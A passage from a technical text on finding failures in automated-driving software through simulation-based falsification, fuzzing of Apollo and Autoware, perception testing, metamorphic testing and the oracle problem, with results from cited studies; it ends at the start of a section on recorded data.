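When several rules interact over many seconds, a computer can search for failures that an engineer would struggle to find by reading them. This is called falsification. The engineer first describes a scenario using variable parameters, such as the distance and speed of a car that cuts in. A simulator runs the scenario with the planning software controlling the vehicle and records the result. A formula for the required property then converts the recording into a margin, which is positive if the vehicle satisfied the property and negative if it violated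 it. An optimiser chooses new parameter values to try to lower the margin, and the cycle repeats until the search finds a violation or runs out of time.

*Workflows for safety engineers*, guidance from ASAM, a standards body for simulation formats, includes a suitable property. A hazard exists when the gap to the vehicle ahead is under 1 m and the automated vehicle is travelling faster than 10 km/h. Above that speed, the margin would be the smallest gap minus 1 m. The margin lets the optimiser identify which of two safe runs came closer to a violation, which a pass or fail result would not.

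Take a car that moves into the lane at distance *d* ahead of the automated vehicle and travels more slowly than it by *v*. If the automated vehicle reacts after time *t* and brakes at *a*, the smallest gap is

*d* − *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*)

With *v* = 10 m/s, *t* = 0.5 s and *a* = 6 m/s², the automated vehicle closes in by 5 m before it brakes and by 8.3 m while braking. A cut-in at 15 m therefore leaves a gap of 1.7 m.

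Now suppose the planner ignores cars in the next lane until their centre enters the automated vehicle's lane. If a car 1.8 m wide drifts sideways at 0.9 m/s, its centre crosses the line one second after its edge. That adds 1 s to *t* and gives a result of −8.3 m, which means the automated vehicle would have needed another 8.3 m. It uses up all 15 m before it starts to brake and hits the car at a closing speed of 36 km/h.

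A search that doesn't know about the rule might proceed like this, with the property simplified to a gap above zero:

| Test | Distance at cut-in | Closing speed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | 5 m/s | 30.4 m |
| 2 | 30 m | 5 m/s | 20.4 m |
| 3 | 30 m | 10 m/s | 6.7 m |
| 4 | 20 m | 10 m/s | −3.3 m |

More tests around the fourth test would show that, at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the vehicle crashes whenever the other car cuts in closer than 23.3 m. A vehicle that reacted when the other car's edge crossed the line could avoid a crash at distances down to 13.3 m. The engineer would therefore look at the logs of crashes between those two distances, notice that braking always starts half a second after the other car's centre crosses the line, and find the rule responsible in the code.

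The rule also applies to cases that the search never tried. The added delay is half the other vehicle's width divided by its sideways speed, so a lorry 2.5 m wide adds about 1.4 s. A car that straddles the line and comes no further would never count as being in the lane. The search could not find either case if it varied only distance and closing speed.

The rule contributes little to crashes at distances below 13.3 m, because even a vehicle that reacted promptly would crash. An optimiser that only minimises the margin will converge on these crashes, since the shortest distance and highest closing speed give the lowest margins. The engineer has to restrict the parameter ranges, compare each run with what a competent driver could have achieved, or account for the scenario's probability.

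Failures of real software can form similar regions. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) includes tests of lane changes by Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, over grids of values for two distances. In one grid the failures form a single block, so a search that has found one failure can find more by testing nearby values.

### Choosing the next test

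Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model estimates the margin at untried parameter values and the uncertainty of each estimate, and the optimiser uses both to choose the most promising test to run next. This method suits slow simulators and scenarios with few parameters. Evolutionary search keeps the scenarios with the lowest margins, changes or combines them at random, and repeats this over many generations. It usually needs more runs but works better for complicated scenarios.

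Adaptive stress testing treats a scenario as a sequence of choices, such as whether another driver brakes in the next half-second. It uses reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and reward, to find the most likely failures under a given probability model (*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, 2020). In the cut-in example, it would rank a crash at 22 m above one at 5 m if drivers seldom cut in that close. This ranking depends on the accuracy of the probability model. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) reviews algorithms for this kind of search.

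None of these methods proves that a planner is safe. A search that ends without a violation shows only that the optimiser found none in the time available, within the parameters the engineer chose.

### What fuzzing found in Apollo

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of varied inputs to make it fail. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, used the structure of Apollo's planner to guide it. Apollo 7.0 assigns each moment of driving to a category, such as following a lane or turning at a traffic light, and applies different rules in each. They extracted 80 possible transitions between categories from the code and tested 30 of them, with one other vehicle travelling in the same direction. From 712 starting scenarios, an evolutionary search produced 20,635 tests. In 520 of these, the vehicle crashed, stood still for too long or failed to complete its task:

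| Outcome | Tests |
|---|---|
| Crash or standstill while borrowing the next lane or edging around an object | 91 |
| Crash with a vehicle that cut in or had stopped | 22 |
| Failure at a turn or after a change of route | 186 |
| Standstill behind a vehicle, at a stop sign or at a junction | 58 |
| Failed emergency stop or failure to pull over | 157 |
| Destination not reached for another reason | 6 |

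At most 113 of the 520 were crashes, so a search that looked only for collisions would have missed most of these problems.

Kim and colleagues traced the failures to 15 causes, of which 14 were previously unknown. One cause was a threshold in Apollo, which treats two lanes as neighbours only if their centres are no more than 3.8 m apart, a limit it calculates from the lane widths and a 0.3 m allowance. The lane centres on the test map were 3.88 m apart, so the planner never prepared a path into the next lane and the vehicle couldn't reach its destination.

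Another cause was an interaction between two rules that are each reasonable, so an engineer who read either one alone could easily miss it. Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall at the line, and only its stop-sign rules can remove the wall. If the vehicle changes its route after its nose has crossed the line, Apollo switches to its lane-following rules, so the wall stays and the vehicle waits forever.

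After four of the 15 causes were patched, the corresponding failures disappeared and later tests showed no obvious side effects. This is better evidence for a diagnosis than reading logs. In a separate nine-hour comparison, purely random tests found four distinct problems and the full method found ten.

The study lists a "triggering condition" for each cause, but most of these describe the planner's internal state, such as its having decided to borrow a lane when the crash occurred. As ISO uses the term, the triggering condition for the threshold would be a road whose lane centres are more than 3.8 m apart, which an engineer has to work out from the cause.

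Hand-written code also lets engineers measure which rules the search has exercised. In the code that Kim and colleagues examined, the tests covered 63% of the decisions. The tests never reached the rules for creeping forward during a right turn at traffic lights, because the vehicle's settings always made it go too fast for those rules to apply, but an engineer can still read them.

Fuzzing can directly expose an omitted requirement. In *Coverage-based Scene Fuzzing for Virtual Autonomous Driving Testing* (2021), with stopped vehicles ahead and to its right, Apollo borrowed the lane on its left and crossed a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. The likely reason, found in the source code, was that Apollo did not check the type of line bounding the lane it borrowed. In a small search of 40 iterations, the fuzzer found two collisions and one near-collision, while an older fuzzer found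 one near-collision and random testing found nothing.

### Perfect object lists

A simulator can pass the true position and type of every object directly to the planner. This makes tests faster and the results easier to interpret, but the search then can't find gaps in perception.

*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) presented PlanFuzz, a tool that tested the planning rules of Apollo and of Autoware, another open-source driving system. PlanFuzz supplied the true type, size and shape of each added object to exclude perception errors, so the violations it found came from the planner. In one, Apollo stopped permanently because of a static obstacle while following its lane. In another, a vehicle kept Apollo from changing lanes, so it never reached its destination. Conrad and Schildbach also assumed that the planner's inputs were correct, so neither method can find failures caused by perception errors.

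*DriveFuzz* (2022) ran the whole driving system, including perception. Of the 34 bugs it found, 18 were in Autoware, 13 in a simpler program called Behavior Agent and three in the simulator, CARLA. A failure in simulation therefore isn't always caused by the vehicle. To locate a bug, the team replayed the recording and checked in turn whether the sensors had measured the scene accurately, perception had interpreted it correctly and the planner had found a path.

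*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) also kept perception running. In one test, Apollo detected a pedestrian, lost the detection for a few frames, and planned a new path as if nobody was there. By the time it detected the pedestrian again, it was too late to avoid a collision. The search would not have found this failure with a perfect object list, because the pedestrian would never have disappeared from it. The planner also contributed by disregarding the pedestrian after a few missed frames.

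Kim and colleagues do not specify how they ran perception. In one of their collisions, Apollo reliably detected a stopped car only from about 20 m away, so the planner evidently did not always receive perfect data. They still attribute the crash to planning, because the vehicle could have stopped within 20 m but the planner prioritised a comfortable ride over full braking.

A perfect list also helps with diagnosis. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) replaces the output of Apollo's perception with the simulator's true data to attribute violations to modules. If a crash no longer happens after the replacement, perception contributed to it.

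Often no single module causes a collision. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) ran two older fuzzers on Pylot, a research driving system, and checked each module for errors shortly before every collision. Of the 98 collisions found by the first fuzzer, 47 did not come from one module alone, and neither did 190 of the 265 found by the second. The study also added errors to the output of one module at a time in scenarios that had gone well. Changing the size or position of detected objects by up to 10% caused a failure in about 3% of runs, and changing it by up to 50% caused one in 19%. A search that includes the whole vehicle therefore filters out many perception errors that are harmless in the scenarios tested, though some of them might matter in others.

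A perfect list would be enough to expose the planner's heading rule in the scene with the car towed backwards, but most searches would never create that scene. The other vehicle in Kim and colleagues' tests follows an ordinary steering model, so it travels in the direction it faces. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) favours scenarios that differ in how surrounding vehicles influence the automated vehicle's actions, but it describes those surroundings only by which areas contain a vehicle, so a towed car and an ordinary one have the same description.

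The search would also need to check the right property, because a collision check would pass the run if nothing was close behind the vehicle. ASAM gives "decelerates without a reason" as an example of faulty behaviour to monitor, and checking for that would catch the unnecessary braking.

The car on the flat trailer is a different problem because the fault is in perception. The search gives the planner a perfect object list with the correct distance, so it never runs the faulty distance formula.

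### From one failure to a condition, with language models

A search produces individual failures, and an engineer must then find out which details of each one matter. ASAM recommends extracting the underlying scenario, varying its parameters to see which affect the outcome, and recording the triggering condition with an estimate of how often it occurs. It also advises removing details that may be accidental. If a car cutting in caused the failure, for instance, the engineer should ask whether a lorry or motorcycle cutting in would also cause it.

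Language models can propose such variations. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) starts from failures that a fuzzer has already found in Autoware. A language model suggests changes to the other vehicles, the route or the weather, fixed rules turn the suggestions into valid scenarios, and people review the simulated results. However, similar symptoms can have different causes. When a language model received only the label of one failure, a collision, it produced a scenario in which the vehicle ran a red light instead.

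Giving the model a description of the cause raised the share of variants that clearly reproduced it by 6.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the gain was 10.6 points (*p* = 0.011). The benefit is modest, but variants that no longer fail are also useful because they show where the triggering condition ends.

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to find failures. One model, running on a laptop, takes descriptions of the system, its environment and its requirements and writes scenarios. A second model criticises them, and the first revises them. After simulation, the program requests similar scenarios if the system did badly and new ones if it did well.

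Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles around a circular room while avoiding obstacles. Each method supplied 512 scenarios, and the robot attempted each one 50 times. It succeeded in roughly 80% of attempts in randomly generated scenarios. In scenarios from the language models, it succeeded less often and hit more obstacles. They identified a dense cluster of obstacles near the start as a triggering condition from the descriptions of the worst scenarios.

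The comparison does not show that the language models placed obstacles more cleverly. They mostly used the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, whereas the random scenarios had a minimum of one or five obstacles and a maximum of ten, with between one and 20 tiles. A fuller room is harder whatever the layout, so random layouts with ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer baseline.

The descriptions also need checking, because the language model writes them before the simulation. In one case, it thinned out the obstacles near the start of a scenario and described the change as "improving reliability and reducing crash count". Collisions over 50 attempts fell from 144 to 89, but timeouts rose from 2 to 15. An engineer would have to vary the cluster alone to confirm that it is the trigger. The obstacles also never move, so the results are weak evidence of how well the approach would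 work in traffic.

### Planners without readable rules

The robot's navigation is learned, and learned planners for vehicles raise the same difficulty. Some take a list of objects and output a path, while end-to-end systems use a network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. Neither kind necessarily contains code that defines when a car has entered the lane or which road markings the vehicle may cross, so an engineer can't list those assumptions and look for exceptions.

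An engineer can still read some specifications, including the speed limit in the operational design domain, the length of the planned path, any hand-written check that can reject that path, and the reward used in reinforcement learning. Hodge and colleagues' robot gains one point for each correct tile and loses one for a collision, so it can hit an obstacle on the way to a tile and still score zero overall, even though the safety requirement is zero collisions. The robot sometimes pushes obstacles out of the way when it is boxed in, which is consistent with that reward.

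A planner that learns by imitating recorded drivers has no such reward to inspect, and its gaps lie in the recordings. If few drivers met a car straddling the line, the planner has a training-data gap. If some braked for such a car and others did not, the effect resembles that of a labelling gap.

Falsification needs only parameters, a simulator and a margin, so it works the same way on a learned planner that receives an object list. For an end-to-end system, the simulator must also generate realistic sensor data. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) tests such systems with both *CCTest* and the CARLA Leaderboard. Searching over the images and point clouds themselves is a separate technique, in which it is hard to decide which outputs are correct.

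If a learned planner reacted too late to cut-ins, a search could still find that it crashes between 13.3 m and 23.3 m. But the engineer would have no rule for predicting how it would handle a wide lorry or a car that straddles the line, and would have to test both. Even within that region, safe results at 18 m and 20 m would not guarantee one at 19 m. Swapping in a perfect object list also doesn't help with an end-to-end system that has no such list to replace.

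With hand-written code, an engineer can check whether a change affects the rule behind a known failure. After retraining a network, the team has to rerun the known failures and their variants, and then search for new ones.

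## Searching for failures of learned perception

A search for perception errors has to generate the data the sensors would record and run the perception network on it. This makes it harder than a search that can use a perfect object list.

A perception system has many more possible inputs than the cut-in example, which had two parameters, distance and closing speed. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Nearly all of these images look like static, so a useful search varies something meaningful, such as the position of a car or the brightness of the scene.

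The margin is also a poorer guide for the optimiser. Suppose an emergency braking system relies on a network that detects whether there is a car ahead. As long as the network detects the car, a slightly darker image doesn't change how the vehicle brakes, so the margin stays the same even when a failure is near. At some brightness the network misses the car and the margin drops suddenly. The optimiser could follow the network's confidence score instead, but this helps only if confidence falls gradually before the failure.

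A learned perception system has no explicit rules to inspect, so when the search finds a failure, the engineer must change one thing at a time in the failing image to learn what contributed to it.

### Searching the network and the vehicle separately

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, split the search to make it manageable. Their main example is a simulated emergency braking system in a vehicle approaching a stationary car. Radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, a camera and an image classifier have to detect the car. The search covers initial speeds up to 40 mph, initial distances up to 60 m, and the camera image.

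The method first simulates the vehicle with an imaginary classifier that is always right, then with one that is always wrong. If the vehicle avoids a crash with both, the classifier doesn't matter at that speed and distance. If it crashes with both, a better classifier wouldn't help. The remaining combinations of speed and distance, which are safe with the first classifier but not with the second, form the region of uncertainty, the only region where the real network's errors can cause a crash.

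They then examined two real networks on their own, AlexNet and Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They generated pictures of a car on a desert road and sampled 1,000 combinations of sideways position, distance and brightness. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane but missed many in the middle of the road. Inception-v3 did better overall, but one of its errors was surrounded by correct results, and a gradient-based optimiser could easily miss an isolated error like this.

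Finally, they put the two halves together and simulated the vehicle with pictures that AlexNet had misclassified:

| Initial speed | Initial distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Crash |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Crash |
| 24 mph | 35 m | No crash |
| 25 mph | 45 m | No crash |
| 28 mph | 50 m | No crash |

An engineer could hardly have guessed this pattern, since the vehicle crashed from 40 m but not from 35 m at almost the same speed. For the crashes at 27 and 31 mph, the researchers moved the car from the middle of the road to one side, and the vehicle then stopped in time. Within the model, this is good evidence that the car's sideways position is part of the triggering condition. Inception-v3's isolated error was harmless because it occurred at about 5 m, where the system relies on radar.

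Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia suggest that AlexNet may have seen too few cars in the middle of the road during training, but they did not check the training data. They tested both networks, which were general image classifiers, against a single background, so the results provide little evidence about the detectors in real vehicles.

In a second example, they trained a small network on 1,000 road images to recognise cows. It classified 95% of the validation images correctly. When they varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the image, they found a cluster of errors that was not visible in the average accuracy. Most of the failing images they tried in simulation led to a collision with the cow.

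### Searching with Scenic and VerifAI

A simulator with realistic graphics makes it possible to search for failures of the whole system at once. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit for this. The user describes the scene in Scenic, a programming language in which a value can be a range or a probability distribution. For example, a short Scenic program can place a car between 4 and 10 m ahead of the automated vehicle and require that it isn't in a junction. VerifAI draws scenes from the program, runs them in the simulator and calculates the margin. It saves the failures in a table with a column for each property of the scene. An engineer can then look for values that the failures have in common, which partly makes up for the lack of a readable cause.

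In one test, a broken-down car and some traffic cones block the lane. A network estimates the distance to the cones, and the vehicle starts to change lanes when they are less than 15 m away. The search varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the automated vehicle's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange. The vehicle then changed lanes too late and hit the car.

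An analyst could have derived the same condition from Xing and colleagues' ontology, which includes objects that resemble their background. The search found it without using that category, but only because someone had allowed the car's colour to vary.

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues judge the network by what the vehicle does, because they consider it extremely difficult or even impossible to write a formal specification of perception. An engineer can require the vehicle to keep its distance from the cones without defining which pixels make up a cone. Like other searches that test the whole vehicle, their method misses perception errors that happen to be harmless in the simulated scene.

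### Corruption benchmarks and injected errors

Testing perception on corrupted real images takes less work than building scenes, and the original labels usually remain valid. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark, applies corruptions such as noise, blur and frost to ImageNet photographs at five fixed severity levels.

The five corruption strengths in ImageNet-C leave gaps in the range of damage tested. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured visible damage on a scale from 0, for an unchanged image, to 1, for an image with no visual information left. For the nine corruptions checked, ImageNet-C covered between 33% of this scale (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness). It contained almost no images with mild Gaussian noise. Two networks had nearly the same benchmark score for that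 noise but differed when the test covered the whole scale.

They also retrained a standard network, ResNet-50, on about 12,000 images with more varied damage, which raised its average accuracy under frost from 43% to 58%. Its weakness therefore came partly from a gap in the training data, in image quality rather than in the kinds of object shown.

Testers can damage LiDAR data in the same way, for instance with the routines that Possenti and colleagues released. But a benchmark score doesn't show whether a vehicle would become dangerous. Expósito Jiménez, Macher and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems*, inject the damage into a working driving system, which then has to act on the degraded point cloud. In a scenario with an obstacle and a top speed of 80 km/h, they cut off the LiDAR's view at several distances:

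| LiDAR range | Runs with a collision | Assumed probability of this range or less |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0% | 37% |
| 45 m | 0% | 14% |
| 30 m | 66% | 5% |
| 20 m | 100% | 1.8% |
| 15 m | 100% | 0.7% |

The useful result is the limit between 45 and 30 m, which a team can turn into a requirement for the sensor or for the speed in poor visibility. The risk estimate is weaker because each probability in the last column is the one above it divided by about 2.72, the constant *e*, which looks like a convenient formula rather than a measurement of weather. With these numbers, the calculated risk is greatest at 20 m, but it would be greatest at 30 m if a range of 30 m or less were nearly five times as common as one of 20 m or less.

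In a second test, the researchers added noise to the point cloud. At a noise density of 0.75%, the vehicle behaved hazardously in every run, but it collided only when the density reached about 6%. Needless braking for false obstacles could explain this pattern.

Injection shows how much degradation the rest of the vehicle can tolerate, but engineers need another method, such as the fog calculation, to find out which weather causes that much degradation. Injection and corruption benchmarks reveal little about how the system handles an unfamiliar object in a clear image, because both start from familiar scenes and make them harder to see.

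### Metamorphic testing

All of these tests require a known right answer for each image. Metamorphic testing instead checks a relation between two outputs. The tester runs the software on one input, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and runs the software again. If the two outputs break the relation, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody knows what either should have been.

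In early 2018, testers tested Apollo's LiDAR perception this way. Apollo uses a map to discard LiDAR points outside the road, and a network then detects obstacles in the remaining points. A few extra points far from the road should therefore never make an obstacle on the road disappear. The testers added points at random positions outside the road area to 1,000 recorded frames, most of which had over 100,000 points.

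| Points added | Frames in which Apollo reported fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, adding ten points was enough to stop the perception system from detecting a pedestrian. Baidu's engineers confirmed the problem and suggested training the network on such data.

The percentages could be too low or too high. The testers compared only the number of obstacles, so they would have overlooked a frame in which Apollo lost a pedestrian and gained a false obstacle. They would also have counted an improvement as an error if Apollo had reported a false obstacle in the original frame but not in the altered one. They also left out Apollo's tracking software, which might keep track of an obstacle missed in a single frame.

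More training may not be the right fix either, because the fault could lie in the map filter. If the filter worked perfectly, the network would receive the same points in both runs, so an engineer should compare the network's inputs before changing the network.

The method also works for cameras. In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) changed the brightness of parts of a driving scene and found that Apollo's detections became inconsistent.

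A metamorphic relation is a small piece of specification that somebody has to think of. It also can't expose an error that stays the same in both runs. For example, a network that never recognises people lying in the road will pass every test that only changes the brightness of images of them.

### The oracle problem

An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right or wrong. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) use a scheme in which every test needs a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference, which is knowledge of the ideal result. For recordings from real roads, the reference comes from annotators or better sensors, and both make mistakes. A simulator seems to provide the reference without annotators or extra sensors, because it places every object and records its exact position.

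The simulator's list of objects contains only what its developers decided to count as an object. Most simulators would treat a poster of a woman on a bus shelter as a picture on a surface, so the list has no person there. If the network reports a pedestrian, the test records a false detection, and hardly anyone would object. People would find it harder to agree about a mannequin left on the pavement, a passenger visible through the window of a parked car, or a parent carrying a child. A car on a trailer may be one object or two, depending on how the 3D model was built. If the list has one and the network reports two, the search records an error, although the planner may need two.

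Search can therefore confirm failures only against a rule that someone has already chosen. It exposes a specification gap when people look at the results and disagree about the verdict. A team could encourage this by showing failing images to several reviewers, without the simulator's answer, and asking what the system should report:

| Reviewers' answers | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| They agree with the simulator | Training-data gap or performance insufficiency |
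| They agree with each other but not with the simulator | Wrong oracle |
| They disagree with each other | Omitted requirement or labelling gap |

The reviewers should also see some images that passed. If the simulator's developers and the annotators of the training data made the same questionable labeling choice, the network's output will match the simulator's labels and the search will find no failure.

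Often there is no agreed, written rule. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed practitioners for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) and found that they had difficulty specifying requirements in advance. The problems they described included edge cases and specifications for data and annotations.

Judging the vehicle's behaviour avoids some of these disputes. Most people would want a vehicle to stop for a mannequin lying in its lane, however the network classifies it. But somebody must still decide when braking is unnecessary. Stopping for a mannequin on the pavement would be a fault, while slowing down for a person standing there might be sensible.

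### Writing down what perception should do

To specify perception more fully, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose a concept specification in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*. For pedestrians, it may list pose, size, movement and activity, along with features that affect how easy they are to detect, such as lighting, clothing and how much of the body is hidden. A search can use this list as its parameters, although the list doesn't settle what counts as a pedestrian.

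*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a definition is hard to write because a logical specification uses symbols, whereas the network receives an array of pixels. A tester's program can't use the rule that a pedestrian has a head and two legs until another rule defines which pixels form a leg. Hoss and colleagues report the view that defining a training set is the only way to specify perception fully. That view supports counting the dataset and its labelling rules as part of the specification.

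Developers can set numerical limits on perception errors without deciding what the errors mean. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, requires the network to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. It also requires that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the network miss no pedestrian within 80 m in more than one frame.

The sequence rule is stricter. With independent misses and a 7% miss rate, about 4% of sequences would contain two or more misses, and the miss rate would have to fall to about 3% to meet the rule. If misses came in long runs, more sequences would fail. The rule therefore limits the failures that matter most for braking, which an average miss rate can hide. But a tester who applies either requirement to a mannequin still has to decide whether it counts as a pedestrian.

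### Human performance as the requirement

Another proposal is to use human vision as the standard. Researchers first used people to estimate how much detectors could improve. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) had experts mark pedestrians in single images from a road dataset. In *Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018), which used colour and thermal images, the best detectors missed eight times as many pedestrians as people did at the same rate of false detections. One reason given is that people can easily tell a sculpture from a living person.

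Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turn the comparison with human vision into a requirement that a change to an image shouldn't affect the network's decision if it doesn't affect a person's. They chose eight changes, including frost, blur and noise, and used the CV-HAZOP checklist to confirm that each could be hazardous. About 2,000 people then looked at altered and unaltered photographs for 0.2 seconds each and said whether each one showed a car.

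From the answers, they estimated how much visible damage people tolerate before their performance drops significantly. For frost, people's accuracy held until the damage reached 0.84 on the scale from 0 to 1. Within that range, the network must be at least as accurate as it is on unaltered images. It should also give the same answer as it did before the change. This second requirement is a metamorphic relation with a limit taken from human vision, and testers can check it on unlabelled images.

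None of the 13 networks tested satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence, but some of these results were inconclusive. With noise, for example, ResNet-50 was 0.45 percentage points less accurate than on unaltered images, but the standard error was 0.61 points, so the test could not establish whether the network met the requirement. On the larger photographs, networks typically fell short on accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points. On a dataset of very small images, the shortfall ranged from about 0.8 to 8 points.

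The approach is attractive because it replaces an engineer's arbitrary limit with a measured one. It also has a clear rationale, because the system takes over a task people used to do. But there are several objections to it.

Both requirements compare a network's results on altered images with its results on the originals. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network classifies only one image in three correctly, both before and after the change, yet meets the accuracy requirement. A developer would therefore need a separate requirement for accuracy on unaltered images.

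A 0.2-second glance is also an odd standard for driving. Hu and colleagues limited the time to make the comparison with a network fair, but drivers can usually look for longer and watch how things move, so the measured tolerance could be too low. Besides the label "car", a planner also needs the car's position and where it is going.

Human performance may be the wrong standard in conditions where people see badly. Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 7,718 participants and 14 corruptions. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, and the gap was largest for blur. But when Gaussian noise had destroyed more than about 85% of the visual information, the best three networks were more accurate than people. Radar can also detect objects in fog that no driver would see. Hu and colleagues treat human performance as a minimum, which answers much of this objection, provided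 that developers don't stop at that minimum.

Collecting the human data is expensive because each set of results applies to only one task, one type of image and one type of change. Shen and colleagues found that people performed equally well under four kinds of noise, so one set of human results could be used for all four. But networks performed differently under heavy Gaussian and heavy uniform noise, so testers would still have to run the network on each kind.

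The main weakness of these experiments for finding specification gaps is that they start from images with an accepted label and change only the image quality. They don't test whether a car on a poster should count as a car. The data could still help with that question, because five people judged each image. If they disagreed about an unaltered photograph even when given more time, the labelling rules would probably need attention. Hu and colleagues used the answers to estimate average performance and did not look for such cases.

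### How many simulated failures are real

A search can also find only what its simulator or image generator can produce. If no one has modelled wet snow on a windscreen, the search won't discover that it blinds the camera. The search may also report failures that would never occur on the road, such as those caused by an unnatural texture in an artificial image.

The most direct evidence comes from the track tests in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020). The team used Scenic and VerifAI to test a car running Apollo as it turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They built a detailed digital copy of the track and ran 1,294 simulated tests, about 2% of which were unsafe. They then repeated seven of the tests on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform.

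| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 tests) | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases (3 tests) | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe (2 tests) | 5 | 0 |

Of the eight real runs based on simulated failures, five (62.5%) were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The simulation clearly helped to choose tests, but the percentage is very uncertain because the eight runs came from only two tests. Even if all eight runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would extend from about 24% to 91%. Results also varied widely when the same test was repeated. In one test that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance between car and dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs.

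The figure is even less informative about perception. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path and one to perception. In the perception case, which was the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Another run of the same test was unsafe because of planning, and two others were safe. An unsafe result that recurs on the track may therefore have a different cause from the one in the simulator.

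Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes looking for the same scene in existing recordings. Its program compares the Scenic description of a simulated failure with the labels of real images and returns the images that match. Engineers can then run the network on these images to see if it still fails. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the search from single moments to sequences, such as a car changing lanes to avoid a stationary one. Its program was more accurate than commercial vision-language models and orders of magnitude faster.

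If the query finds nothing, the failure remains unconfirmed, but the empty result may indicate a gap in the training data. But the query can use only what annotators recorded, so if the labels give only each vehicle's type, position and orientation, an engineer can't search directly for vehicles being towed.

Newer simulators rely less on hand-built 3D models. Neural rendering fits a model of a scene to camera and LiDAR recordings from a real drive. It can then generate the data the sensors would have recorded from a slightly different position, or with another vehicle added. In closed-loop simulation, the software generates new sensor data at each step as the automated vehicle brakes or steers, so engineers can test end-to-end systems. Generative world models learn from large collections of driving video and can produce new scenes, for example from a written description.

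These techniques make the images more realistic and the range of scenes wider, but they don't remove either limit. A rendered scene becomes less reliable as the vehicle moves away from the recorded route. If a world model's own training set contains few towed cars, the model may draw them badly or not at all. Its videos also don't automatically come with a list of the objects in them. If a second network supplies the list, that network becomes the oracle and may make the same errors as the network under test.

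### The towed car in a simulator

The main difficulty in testing the car on the flat trailer is building the scene. Once the simulator contains a loaded trailer, the test will show the error in the calculated distance. Reviewers will agree on the distance even if they disagree about whether the car and trailer are one object.

The car towed backwards raises the oracle problem. In a simulation of this scene, the network reports a car facing the automated vehicle. This output is correct if the simulator defines heading as the direction in which the bonnet points, and the network then passes when tested alone. If heading is defined as the direction of travel, the output is wrong by 180 degrees.

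A test of the whole vehicle would record unnecessary braking under either definition. An engineer who compared the two results under the first definition would find a network that meets its requirement, a planner that follows its rule, and a vehicle that brakes hard on a clear road. That should lead the team to ask whether the annotators and the planner's programmers meant the same thing by "heading".

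A metamorphic test could reach the same result without a definition. The tester would turn the towed car to face forwards and leave everything else unchanged. Since the gap and the speeds are the same, the automated vehicle should behave the same way in both runs. The test is simple to run, but the tester has to think of the tow truck scenario first.

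## Finding conditions in recorded data

Recorded drives contain situations that nobody on the development team thought of. If annotators have labelled the vehicles in the recordings, the team can compare a detector's output with the labels and study the errors that no known cause explains. A person or another program still has to recognise what is unusual about the situations in which those errors occur.

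### Scenes that the experts' model explains badly

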